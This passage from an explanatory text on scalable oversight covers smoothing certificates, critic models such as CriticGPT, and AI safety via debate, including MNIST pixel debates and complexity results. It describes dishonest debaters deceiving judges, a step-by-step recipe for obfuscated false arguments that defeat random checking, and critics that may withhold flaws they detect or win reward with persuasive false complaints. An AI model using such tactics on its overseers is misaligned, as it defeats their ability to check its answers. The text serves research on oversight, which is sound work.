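where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. For d = 0.5 this is 61%. It reaches 50% at d = 0.64, and after that "dog" may lose. No real classifier can do worse than this one, so the proof doesn't need to know anything about how the classifier works. That is why, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, smoothing can be applied to any classifier without modifying it. Methods that trace the calculations inside a network can give exact guarantees, but they scale poorly to large models.

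Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest radius this sample can certify is about 3.8σ.

A smoothed classifier got 67% of ImageNet pictures right and could certify correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. Another classifier, smoothed with more noise, could certify 12% of pictures to a radius of 3, but its ordinary accuracy was only 44%. These regions are small compared with the changes allowed in Bunzel's survey, where attackers could change every brightness value by up to 4 steps. In a 224-by-224 picture, the length of such a change can reach 6.1. However, the survey's scores only count failures that particular attacks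 found, while a certificate covers every change within its radius.

More recent work has reduced the loss of accuracy. The best noise strength increases with the radius to be certified, and it varies a lot from picture to picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses one smoothed model to choose the noise for each picture and another to classify it. The certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the certificate's chance of being wrong is at most the sum of the two models' chances of error. On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy over earlier ways of adapting the noise by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These gains are relative, so a 20% improvement would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%. Classifying a picture takes about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing.

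The number of samples is still a serious obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification, but says it usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input. Running a large chatbot that often for every answer would be very expensive. Smoothing was also designed for classification, where each copy's vote goes to one of a fixed list of labels. Two differently worded chatbot answers can both be right, so it's less clear what the votes should be for.

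### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, not that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, imagine a classifier that gives every picture the same label with probability 0.75. It would receive a certificate for every picture despite being useless. A picture that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong answer stays the same under small changes.

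The guarantee also depends on the distance measure used. Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph changes many brightness values, so the result usually lies far outside the radius, although a person sees the same scene. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because they show where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

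The protection is even weaker in everyday use, because drawing 100,000 samples each time would be too slow. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to make it decline much more often by making the votes for the top two labels nearly equal.

None of this seems likely to help with the chatbot that got the dose wrong in its summary of a medical trial. Certifying an evaluator's verdict on the summary would at best show that small changes to the text do not affect the verdict, which could be true even if the evaluator had approved the wrong dose.

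### Models that point out flaws

Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people could reliably recognise a failure during training, and chose injuries partly because non-experts can spot them. A wrong dose is harder to notice. A critic is a model that points out flaws in an answer, so a person can check a specific complaint instead of searching the whole text.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise part of a text and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in three kinds of summary: ones written by the model, ones written honestly by a person, and ones in which a person had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Some readers also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

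Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's help, so even with help they missed more than half. With help, they also found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and the average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

People who see a list of criticisms may simply accept more bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge each criticism the readers had submitted. The writers considered 71% valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't. Since assisted readers submitted more criticisms, they also produced more valid ones, 0.96 per summary compared with 0.62. This is reassuring, but it only covers criticisms that a person had chosen to submit. The task was also fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and they could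 read the summarized texts themselves.

The same experiments suggest that a critic may leave out flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers, then chose between them using either the model's judgement of whether each answer was flawed or a person's rating of how serious the flaw it described was. On summaries, choosing by the model's judgement gave better answers, and this advantage did not shrink as models grew. The model may have detected problems it did not describe. It may also have relied on clues that are not flaws, such as a writing style typical of careless authors. Choosing by the written criticisms gave better answers on two of four artificial tasks.

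### Catching bugs and inventing them

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a model that criticizes computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one. It asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several criticisms of the altered code, and the team used these ratings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

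When the code had a known bug, raters could check critiques against it. Without one, they struggled to verify obscure complaints or notice what a critic had missed, and they agreed with each other less. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's criticism to a person's 63% of the time. This figure may understate how much a critic can add, because people had already caught all of those bugs.

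McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer together with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second person said the criticism revealed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people reviewed "flawless" answers without any criticism, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

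The two percentages come from different groups of answers, because the 24% covers only those in which the critic had reported a problem. Picking out suspicious answers is useful in itself, but it means that the gap between the percentages does not measure how much a criticism helps a person notice problems. Some people may also have lowered a rating because a criticism was persuasive rather than correct. Even taken at face value, the 24% means that the second person did not confirm a serious problem in about three quarters of the answers the critic had flagged.

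CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Its rate was lower than ordinary ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues still called it "quite high". Contractors who edited CriticGPT's criticisms caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They still reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people who worked without a model.

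A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate criticisms and changing how strongly their selection rule favoured longer ones. They did not know which balance would be best for training a model. Both OpenAI experiments used models that are now well out of date, so current critics probably catch more bugs and invent fewer. But a judge who relies on a critic still has to decide which of its claims to believe.

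### Who answers the critic?

Even a fairly good critic can produce mostly false complaints if most answers are sound. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 medical summaries contain a serious error. A critic reports the real error in 90 of them, but also reports a convincing, imaginary error in 180 of the 900 sound summaries. Only a third of its 270 complaints are true. The judge would reject 180 good summaries by accepting every complaint, or miss the 90 real errors by ignoring them all.

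The judge can check some criticisms alone. If the critic claims that the summary gives a dose of 50 milligrams and the trial's table gives 5, the judge only has to look at the table. A claim that the trial used the wrong statistical test is harder to check. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading criticism of a good answer may look just like a good criticism of a bad one. A second copy of the critic may not help, because it may have the same misconception about statistics.

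Training can make this worse. If a critic is rewarded for convincing people, reinforcement learning will favour false complaints that people believe as well as true ones. The inserted bugs in McAleese and colleagues' study gave some protection against this, because the raters knew about at least one real error, but that protection doesn't extend to errors nobody has found yet.

Saunders and colleagues suggested training models to criticise the critics, and McAleese and colleagues thought that a single round of criticism might be much weaker than a longer exchange such as debate. Suppose the trial used the unusual test because its data were heavily skewed, and an appendix explains this. A judge who hears only the criticism may never read the appendix. The model that wrote the summary may be able to cite it, and has an incentive to do so if its reward depends on the judge accepting a sound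 summary.

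## How does an argument between two agents expose an error?

Debate lets the agent that gave an answer reply to its critic, then lets the critic answer the reply, until the disagreement comes down to something the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game that AI agents could learn by self-play. The simplest version goes as follows:

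1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks as winner the agent that said the most useful true thing.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each agent only for winning.

The agent that wrote the medical summary can cite the appendix to defend the trial's statistical test. If the other agent thinks the appendix is wrong, it has to name the figure that shows this, and the judge only has to look at that figure.

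The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent that defends a wrong answer will usually lose, and training will make wrong answers rarer. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year, asked whether it would hold for statements that are hard to fact-check.

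Some early evidence came from people playing the game informally. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. They can say anything, but each can also reveal one pixel, which they cannot fake. In a typical game, the honest player says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit everything around it, so the disagreement narrows to a single pixel, which the honest player reveals. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

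An honest player can also struggle for reasons unrelated to the lie. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described a debate about quantum computing in which he argued for the true answer. The judge misunderstood the question early on and nobody noticed, so for the rest of the debate Irving's case looked weaker than it was. He concluded that judges may need to speak during a debate so that debaters can correct such misunderstandings.

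After training, people can take an agent's first answer without holding a debate. This takes little effort, but nobody challenges that particular answer. For an important question, Irving suggested simulating a thousand debates or having a person judge a few.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose somebody asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins.

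A complete comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and prices, with the objections to each point and the replies. Together these form a tree of possible arguments far too large for anyone to read, and the debate follows only one path through it.

That path is informative because an opponent chose it. Alice could have raised any objection to Bali, and a strong player would have raised the most damaging one. If Bob can answer that objection, he can probably answer the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching professionals play Go. An amateur cannot judge the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

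This works only under rules that would seem odd in an ordinary discussion. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because she has admitted that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. An agent that makes two points should also lose if its opponent refutes one of them, even if the other was more convincing. Human judges may find this second rule hard to accept, because speakers in competitive debating lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered. The debate should also continue after the judge feels sure, since the judge in the holiday debate might have felt sure of Bali at first, then of Alaska when the passport came up.

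A long chain of reasoning can also fit into a short debate. Alice states what the first half of a proof establishes, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they divide that half again. Ten choices narrow a 1,000-step proof to a single step.

Conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are harder to test by argument. A doctor may suspect a disease because of five symptoms, none of which means much alone, and an opponent could dismiss each one separately. Irving and colleagues suggest that agents state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other agent has overstated it. They wanted experiments before relying on this, because people often find such arguments hard to judge.

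Agents also need a way to say that a question is too hard. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob could answer with an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge should reward an agent for admitting ignorance only if the agent can defend the admission, because otherwise agents could win every debate by saying that nobody knows.

### What a limited judge can decide

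Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a more exact idea of how much debate might expand the range of questions a judge can decide. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that answers yes or no and never makes a mistake. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The agents have unlimited computing power.

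Working alone, H can solve the problems in the class P, which are those a fast algorithm can solve. If one agent proposes a solution and H checks it, together they can also solve the problems in NP, such as timetabling puzzles.

On the holiday question, seeing a proposal is not enough, because "Alaska" gives no clue whether somewhere better exists. A second agent can help by trying to name a better place. Alice should win if

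there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes,

where q is the question, x is Alice's destination, y is any alternative Bob might name, and H says yes if x is at least as good as y. If Alice names anything but a best destination, Bob can beat her. So two statements are enough to find the best of a million places, provided that H can compare any two of them and Bob knows them all.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. PSPACE includes all of P and NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

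The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because it uses the textbook result that any such problem can be written as an alternating formula like the one above. Alice chooses values for the "there is" variables and Bob chooses values for the "for every" variables, so Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

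The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem polynomial debate can decide, there is a version of the debate in which the judge inspects only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. In the paper's method, cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation uses about a million logic gates, each combining two bits, the judge reads 20 bits to see which gate Bob means and 3 more for the gate's inputs and output.

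These results show what a reliable judge could achieve with perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. A human judge can err at the one step that decides the debate, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### Counting primes

The same halving works for counting. Suppose Alice lies and says there are 7 prime numbers below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can tell whether one number is prime but doesn't want to test them all.

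Alice first has to divide her total of 7 between the numbers from 0 to 7 and those from 8 to 15. The true counts are 4 and 2, which add up to only 6, so at least one of her two figures must be false. Suppose she claims 4 and 3. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to divide her 3 in the same way. The debate might continue as follows.

| Range Bob picks | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
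| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After Bob's fourth choice, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Until then, the judge only had to check that each pair of figures added up to the count Alice was defending.

Alice could have put the extra prime in a different range, but Bob would have picked that range instead. If she had said 6 and divided it truthfully among the ranges, every count would have been right and Bob could not have won. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start.

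Doubling the range adds only one choice. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, Bob makes 100 choices, and the judge does 100 simple sums and tests one number. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite for finding the count itself takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong. If he guesses, and Alice always keeps one of her two figures true, he has only a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the false claim about 15. Otherwise he ends up disputing something true, and Alice wins with the wrong total.

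Some ordinary questions are awkward to debate in this format. To debate the average height of everyone alive, the agents would have to halve the world's population about 33 times to reach one person, and they would need to know the average height of every group they formed. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that allowing random choices could fix this. The judge could pick a person at random and penalise each agent by the square of the difference between its answer and that person's height, which makes stating the true average the best strategy. He was less sure how to handle a forecaster who has studied years of weather and simply feels that it will rain tomorrow.

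Halving can also check a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. This fails if the steps involve chance. Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible even though the whole sequence is very improbable. Bob then has no faulty step to point to.

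Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that can handle AI systems with random behaviour. In these protocols, the honest debater needs to simulate only a polynomial number of steps instead of the exponential number previously required, even against a dishonest debater who can do exponentially more work.

### How debate differs from amplification

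Debate grew out of Christiano's work on amplification. In the version that Irving and colleagues compare with debate, a person divides a question into subquestions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer itself.

Debate and amplification both search a tree too large for anyone to explore completely, and in theory both can solve any problem in PSPACE. In amplification, though, the person has to think of the right subquestions. Irving gave the example of a group assessing a job application. Nobody in the group wants to be racist, but prejudice still affects each of their answers. They never ask whether the applicant's name has influenced them, but in a debate an agent can win by raising that question.

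An opponent might similarly correct the mistake about the rare disease by counting the healthy people who test positive. But at least one debater has to think of counting them, so debate, like meta-execution, doesn't expose a misconception that both debaters share.

A strong opponent also makes shallow debates more powerful. A debate can settle which of 1,000 destinations is best in two statements, whereas an amplification tree that compares them in pairs needs about ten levels. The gap narrows if the AI that writes the subquestions in amplification is also trained as an opponent and rewarded for exposing inconsistencies in the answers. Irving and colleagues discuss such hybrids and think most features of one method can be transferred to the other.

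### A judge that sees six pixels

Language models in 2018 were not good enough to argue in this way, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, white on black. Their judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a digit, or four in a harder version. Before the debates, they trained it on random selections of non-black pixels, and it named 59.4% of digits correctly from six pixels and 48.2% from four. They did not train it further during the debates.

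The two players saw the whole digit. One argued for the correct label and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels. A player could choose a misleading pixel but could not fake one. The judge then scored each label from the revealed pixels, and the player whose label scored higher won.

A search program chose the moves for both players. For each move, it tried 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge's verdict to decide which moves were promising. The players could therefore consult the judge about the picture they were debating, which gave both the liar and the honest player an excellent opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

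In the main version, the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit before anyone revealed a pixel, which Irving and colleagues call precommitment. They played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the honest player got credit for a picture only by winning all nine. In another version, which was harder for the honest player, the liar did not have to choose a digit and won if the judge gave any wrong label the highest score.

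| How the judge got its pixels | Right with 4 pixels | Right with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not committed | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The debate figures average the games in which the honest player moved first and those in which it moved second. The precommitment figures also average three runs of the search for each lie, because otherwise the liar could benefit from a lucky run. Without this adjustment, the precommitment figures are 83.8% and 87.7%.

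With precommitment, debate removed more than 70% of the judge's errors with either four or six pixels. Without it, debate removed only 22% with four pixels and 37% with six. With four pixels and no precommitment, the judge was right 51.0% of the time when the honest player moved first, barely better than with random pixels.

Requiring the honest player to beat each of the nine lies in a separate game is a fair test. If the pixels were the same in all nine games, the honest player could win them all only if the judge scored the true label above every other label, which the judge must also do to name the digit correctly from random pixels. Precommitment helps because the honest player can choose different pixels against each lie. In an example from OpenAI, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share, and the honest player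 reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. If the liar had not committed to 6, the same pixels might rule out a 6 but make a 9 more plausible.

A fixed judge that is right about 60% of the time on random evidence can be right almost 90% of the time when an adversary chooses half of the evidence and an honest opponent chooses the rest. OpenAI suggested that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. This is encouraging, especially since the judge had never trained on pixels chosen to mislead it. But the experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from good evidence and how much from having an opponent.

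Debate made the judge much more accurate but still left it with adversarial errors. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes had no obvious pattern, whereas the successful lies in debates were concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Lies won on 11.1% of pictures, averaged over the test set, so an adversary who could choose the picture could win more often by choosing digits like these.

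The rules may have been part of the problem. The best evidence against an 8 is often a black spot where an 8 would have a white stroke, but the players could reveal only non-black pixels. Irving and colleagues thought this probably explained the pattern. If so, the honest player sometimes lost because it could not present the evidence it needed, and a better judge would not necessarily have helped.

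Agents in the pixel game also could not lie about the pixels they revealed. In a debate in words, an agent can invent a quotation, so the judge needs some way to check it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) extends the pixel game to any question whose answer depends on basic facts about the world, but still assumes that debaters cannot lie about the facts they reveal.

### Training the judge instead

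Irving and colleagues froze the judge because training it alongside the players would have required the true labels, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Where the labels are available, developers can try to make the judge harder to mislead.

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier called Arthur with two agents that show it small parts of a picture. Merlin chooses parts that should lead Arthur to the right label, and Morgana chooses parts that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur is not told which agent chose the part, and it can answer "Don't know", whereas the judge in the pixel debates had to favour one of two labels even when the pixels fitted both.

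Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can learn a private code. Suppose sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. Merlin could show the sea whenever the picture contains a boat and the sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would get every label right from features that don't indicate the label. Morgana can break the code by showing the sky in a picture of a boat, which Arthur would mislabel as an island. Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to find better evidence.

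Wäldchen and colleagues measure completeness as the share of pictures that Arthur labels correctly with Merlin's evidence, and soundness as the share on which Morgana fails to make Arthur choose the wrong label. They use these to derive a minimum for how reliably Merlin's evidence indicates the class. If both shares are 95%, the two classes are equally common and conditions are otherwise favourable, another picture containing the same evidence belongs to the same class at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee is weaker if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding evidence, or if the misleading features are concentrated in a few pictures. If those features are six times as concentrated in one class as in the other, the minimum falls to 71%.

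Their experiments were small, using pairs of MNIST digits and a table of census data. They see a connection with adversarial robustness, since hiding part of an object should not make a good classifier label it as something else. Judges of open-ended questions, however, usually have no true labels to train on. A learned judge can only imitate human verdicts, and the debaters may exploit errors in either the verdicts or the imitation.

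### What training has to achieve

The debaters in the MNIST experiment could search for good moves directly, but agents that argue in words have to learn how to debate. The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped agents close to an equilibrium would still be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

Training may also fail to settle near an equilibrium. Suppose both agents learn to be honest and, on the way, learn to refute lies. Once neither lies, they get no practice at refuting lies and may forget how. One agent then starts lying again and wins for a while. Developers can reduce this risk by making each agent play against older versions of its opponent as well as the current one. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained this way, although later versions did well without it.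 OpenAI acknowledged that there was no theoretical guarantee that self-play would lead to optimal play or correct statements.

Irving and colleagues designed debate to provide a good training signal for questions that people cannot judge directly, not to make models robust. They say explicitly that it does not address adversarial examples or inputs unlike those in training, and that developers would need other methods for these.

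A debate can expose an error only if one of the agents recognises it. If both debaters are copies of a network that mistakes a bus for an ostrich in one of Szegedy and colleagues' altered photographs, neither has any reason to object. Meta-execution tried to keep each copy of a policy from seeing the whole of a dangerous input, but in debate both agents see all of it.

Using copies does help to match the debaters' strength, which the method also requires. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. But equally capable players may still have unequal positions. In the four-pixel game without precommitment, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. Irving and colleagues suggest letting both agents speak at once, holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side a handicap, as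 Go players do.

Evenly matched debaters can both be too weak to settle a question. In Irving's example, two agents debate whether any black swans exist when there is exactly one in the world. Alice can say that there are none and challenge Bob to find one. If he cannot, she wins with a false claim, although she could not have found the swan either. A flaw in a long argument can be just as hard to find. An argument is called obfuscated when neither debater can locate its flaw, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for such cases.

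## What happens when neither agent can point to the flaw?

An honest debater can know the right answer and still lose. It may run out of turns before its evidence proves anything, or it may be sure its opponent's argument is wrong without being able to say where.

### Evidence that counts only in combination

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey worked out how many turns an honest debater needs in a simplified game. Both debaters know every basic fact about the world. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one fact, which it cannot fake. The judge starts with reasonable expectations and adjusts them correctly after each fact, but ignores why the debaters chose those facts. A debater scores well if the judge's final estimate is closer to its own answer than to its opponent's.

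Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three switches are on, and the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Seeing two switches doesn't help the judge, because the third can still make the total odd or even. In a two-round debate, an honest debater can reveal only two switches, and the opponent can use its turns on something irrelevant. The judge's estimate stays at 50%, so both debaters do best by answering "50%", which is wrong however the switches are set. With a third round, the honest debater can reveal all three switches alone.

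Kovařík and Carey prove in general that debate favours the truth if the answer depends on no more than N facts, but that the error can be as large as possible if the answer depends on N + 1.

Some questions are also much harder for one side. Suppose a factory is safe only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge gives each an independent 50% chance of holding. If the factory is safe, the honest debater has to show that all ten hold. After the first five, the judge still puts the chance that the factory is safe at 1 in 32, even if the opponent has presented no evidence. A dishonest debater can also use up the other's turns by raising problems that look serious but can be explained, like the unusual statistical test in the medical trial.

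Debate does much better when each fact is separate evidence on the question, like the answers of independent survey respondents. Each fact then raises or lowers the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability for to the probability against) by a fixed amount. Each debater reveals the strongest facts for its side, and the order doesn't matter. The judge's final log-odds are off only by the difference between the evidence each side has not revealed.

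A simple check is therefore to swap the order of the speakers. If the result changes a lot, the debate probably doesn't reliably favor the true answer. The four-pixel game without precommitment does badly on this check, because the honest player won much more often when it moved second.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Kovařík and Carey's debaters know everything and only lack time. Real debaters may also lack knowledge.

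At OpenAI in 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues tested debate with people in place of AI agents. One person argued for the right answer to a physics puzzle and another for a wrong one. A typical puzzle was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges who could reason well but found physics hard, so it eventually chose people who answered five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. It aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

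*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water farther than the other. Barnes argued both sides. She believed that without friction the two must squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and so should squirt farther. Since the principle also assumes that no energy is lost, the two arguments could not both be right. Barnes was fairly sure that the Bernoulli argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

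A year later, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters can often construct such obfuscated arguments on purpose. For the trick to work,

- a few wrong steps must be enough to ruin the argument;
- the argument must be so long that somebody who checks steps at random will probably miss them;
- neither debater can know where the wrong steps are, so the honest one can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong;
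- the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that its own argument is different, because the opponent would have found any flaw in it.

Without the last condition, the judge could treat the opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence for the honest side. With it, the judge can hardly distinguish a false argument from a long true argument that a liar attacks by claiming it must contain a mistake. Every step the judge checks in the true argument is correct, as are nearly all the steps in the false one.

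RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factored, is a simple example. Quick tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime by picking a number X and arguing that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a primality test. In the physics debates, they could not find a similar sign that an argument was dishonest.

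Their recipe for building these arguments needs no special knowledge of the subject. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The first statement is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, so a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one is wrong. The liar can defend each statement by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and only one is wrong.

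Checking steps at random doesn't help much, even when there are several flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and 10 of them are wrong. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a correct step, so the chance that 50 checks miss every flaw is about

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605,

or 60%. It takes about 260 different checks to bring that below 5%. If only one step is wrong, 50 checks miss it 95% of the time.

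Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics puzzles. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the most detailed claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

It is hard to say how common the problem is outside physics. Barnes and Christiano thought such arguments could be built for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A reader commenting on their post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was built this way. But an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many physics problems and feel that a certain approach gets messy, which is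 difficult to prove to a layperson.

### What cross-examination repaired

The OpenAI team had already dealt with another trick, in which a liar avoids being caught by changing what its words mean. In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, one debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the water spills over. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would show that the water spills over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The liar could wait to see whether the honest debater attacked the claim that displacement increases or the inference that the water spills over, then choose the meaning that made that step correct.

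Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debater will attack. If it says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it says "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote them to the judge. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle on one version of its argument from the start.

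Language models are easy to copy, but the team needed a substitute for copying when the debaters were people. One idea was to debate in pairs. A debater's teammate would see the debate only up to the disputed statement and answer questions about that statement.

In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination had no equilibrium, because each debater has to coordinate with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent's copies, even though they all run the same model.

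None of this would have helped with the two pipes, because the dishonest debater could have given a precise and consistent answer to every question about the Bernoulli argument. Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater commit to every detail, but the honest debater still has to know which detail is false.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, without some better idea, debate could be trusted in two cases. Either the argument is short enough for the honest debater to go through all of it, or it is robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Each of the two main theoretical replies develops one of these cases.

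### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that people could check, so the judge only has to look at the step Bob disputes. One flaw in 1,000 steps is no longer a problem, because an honest Bob has enough compute to check them all.

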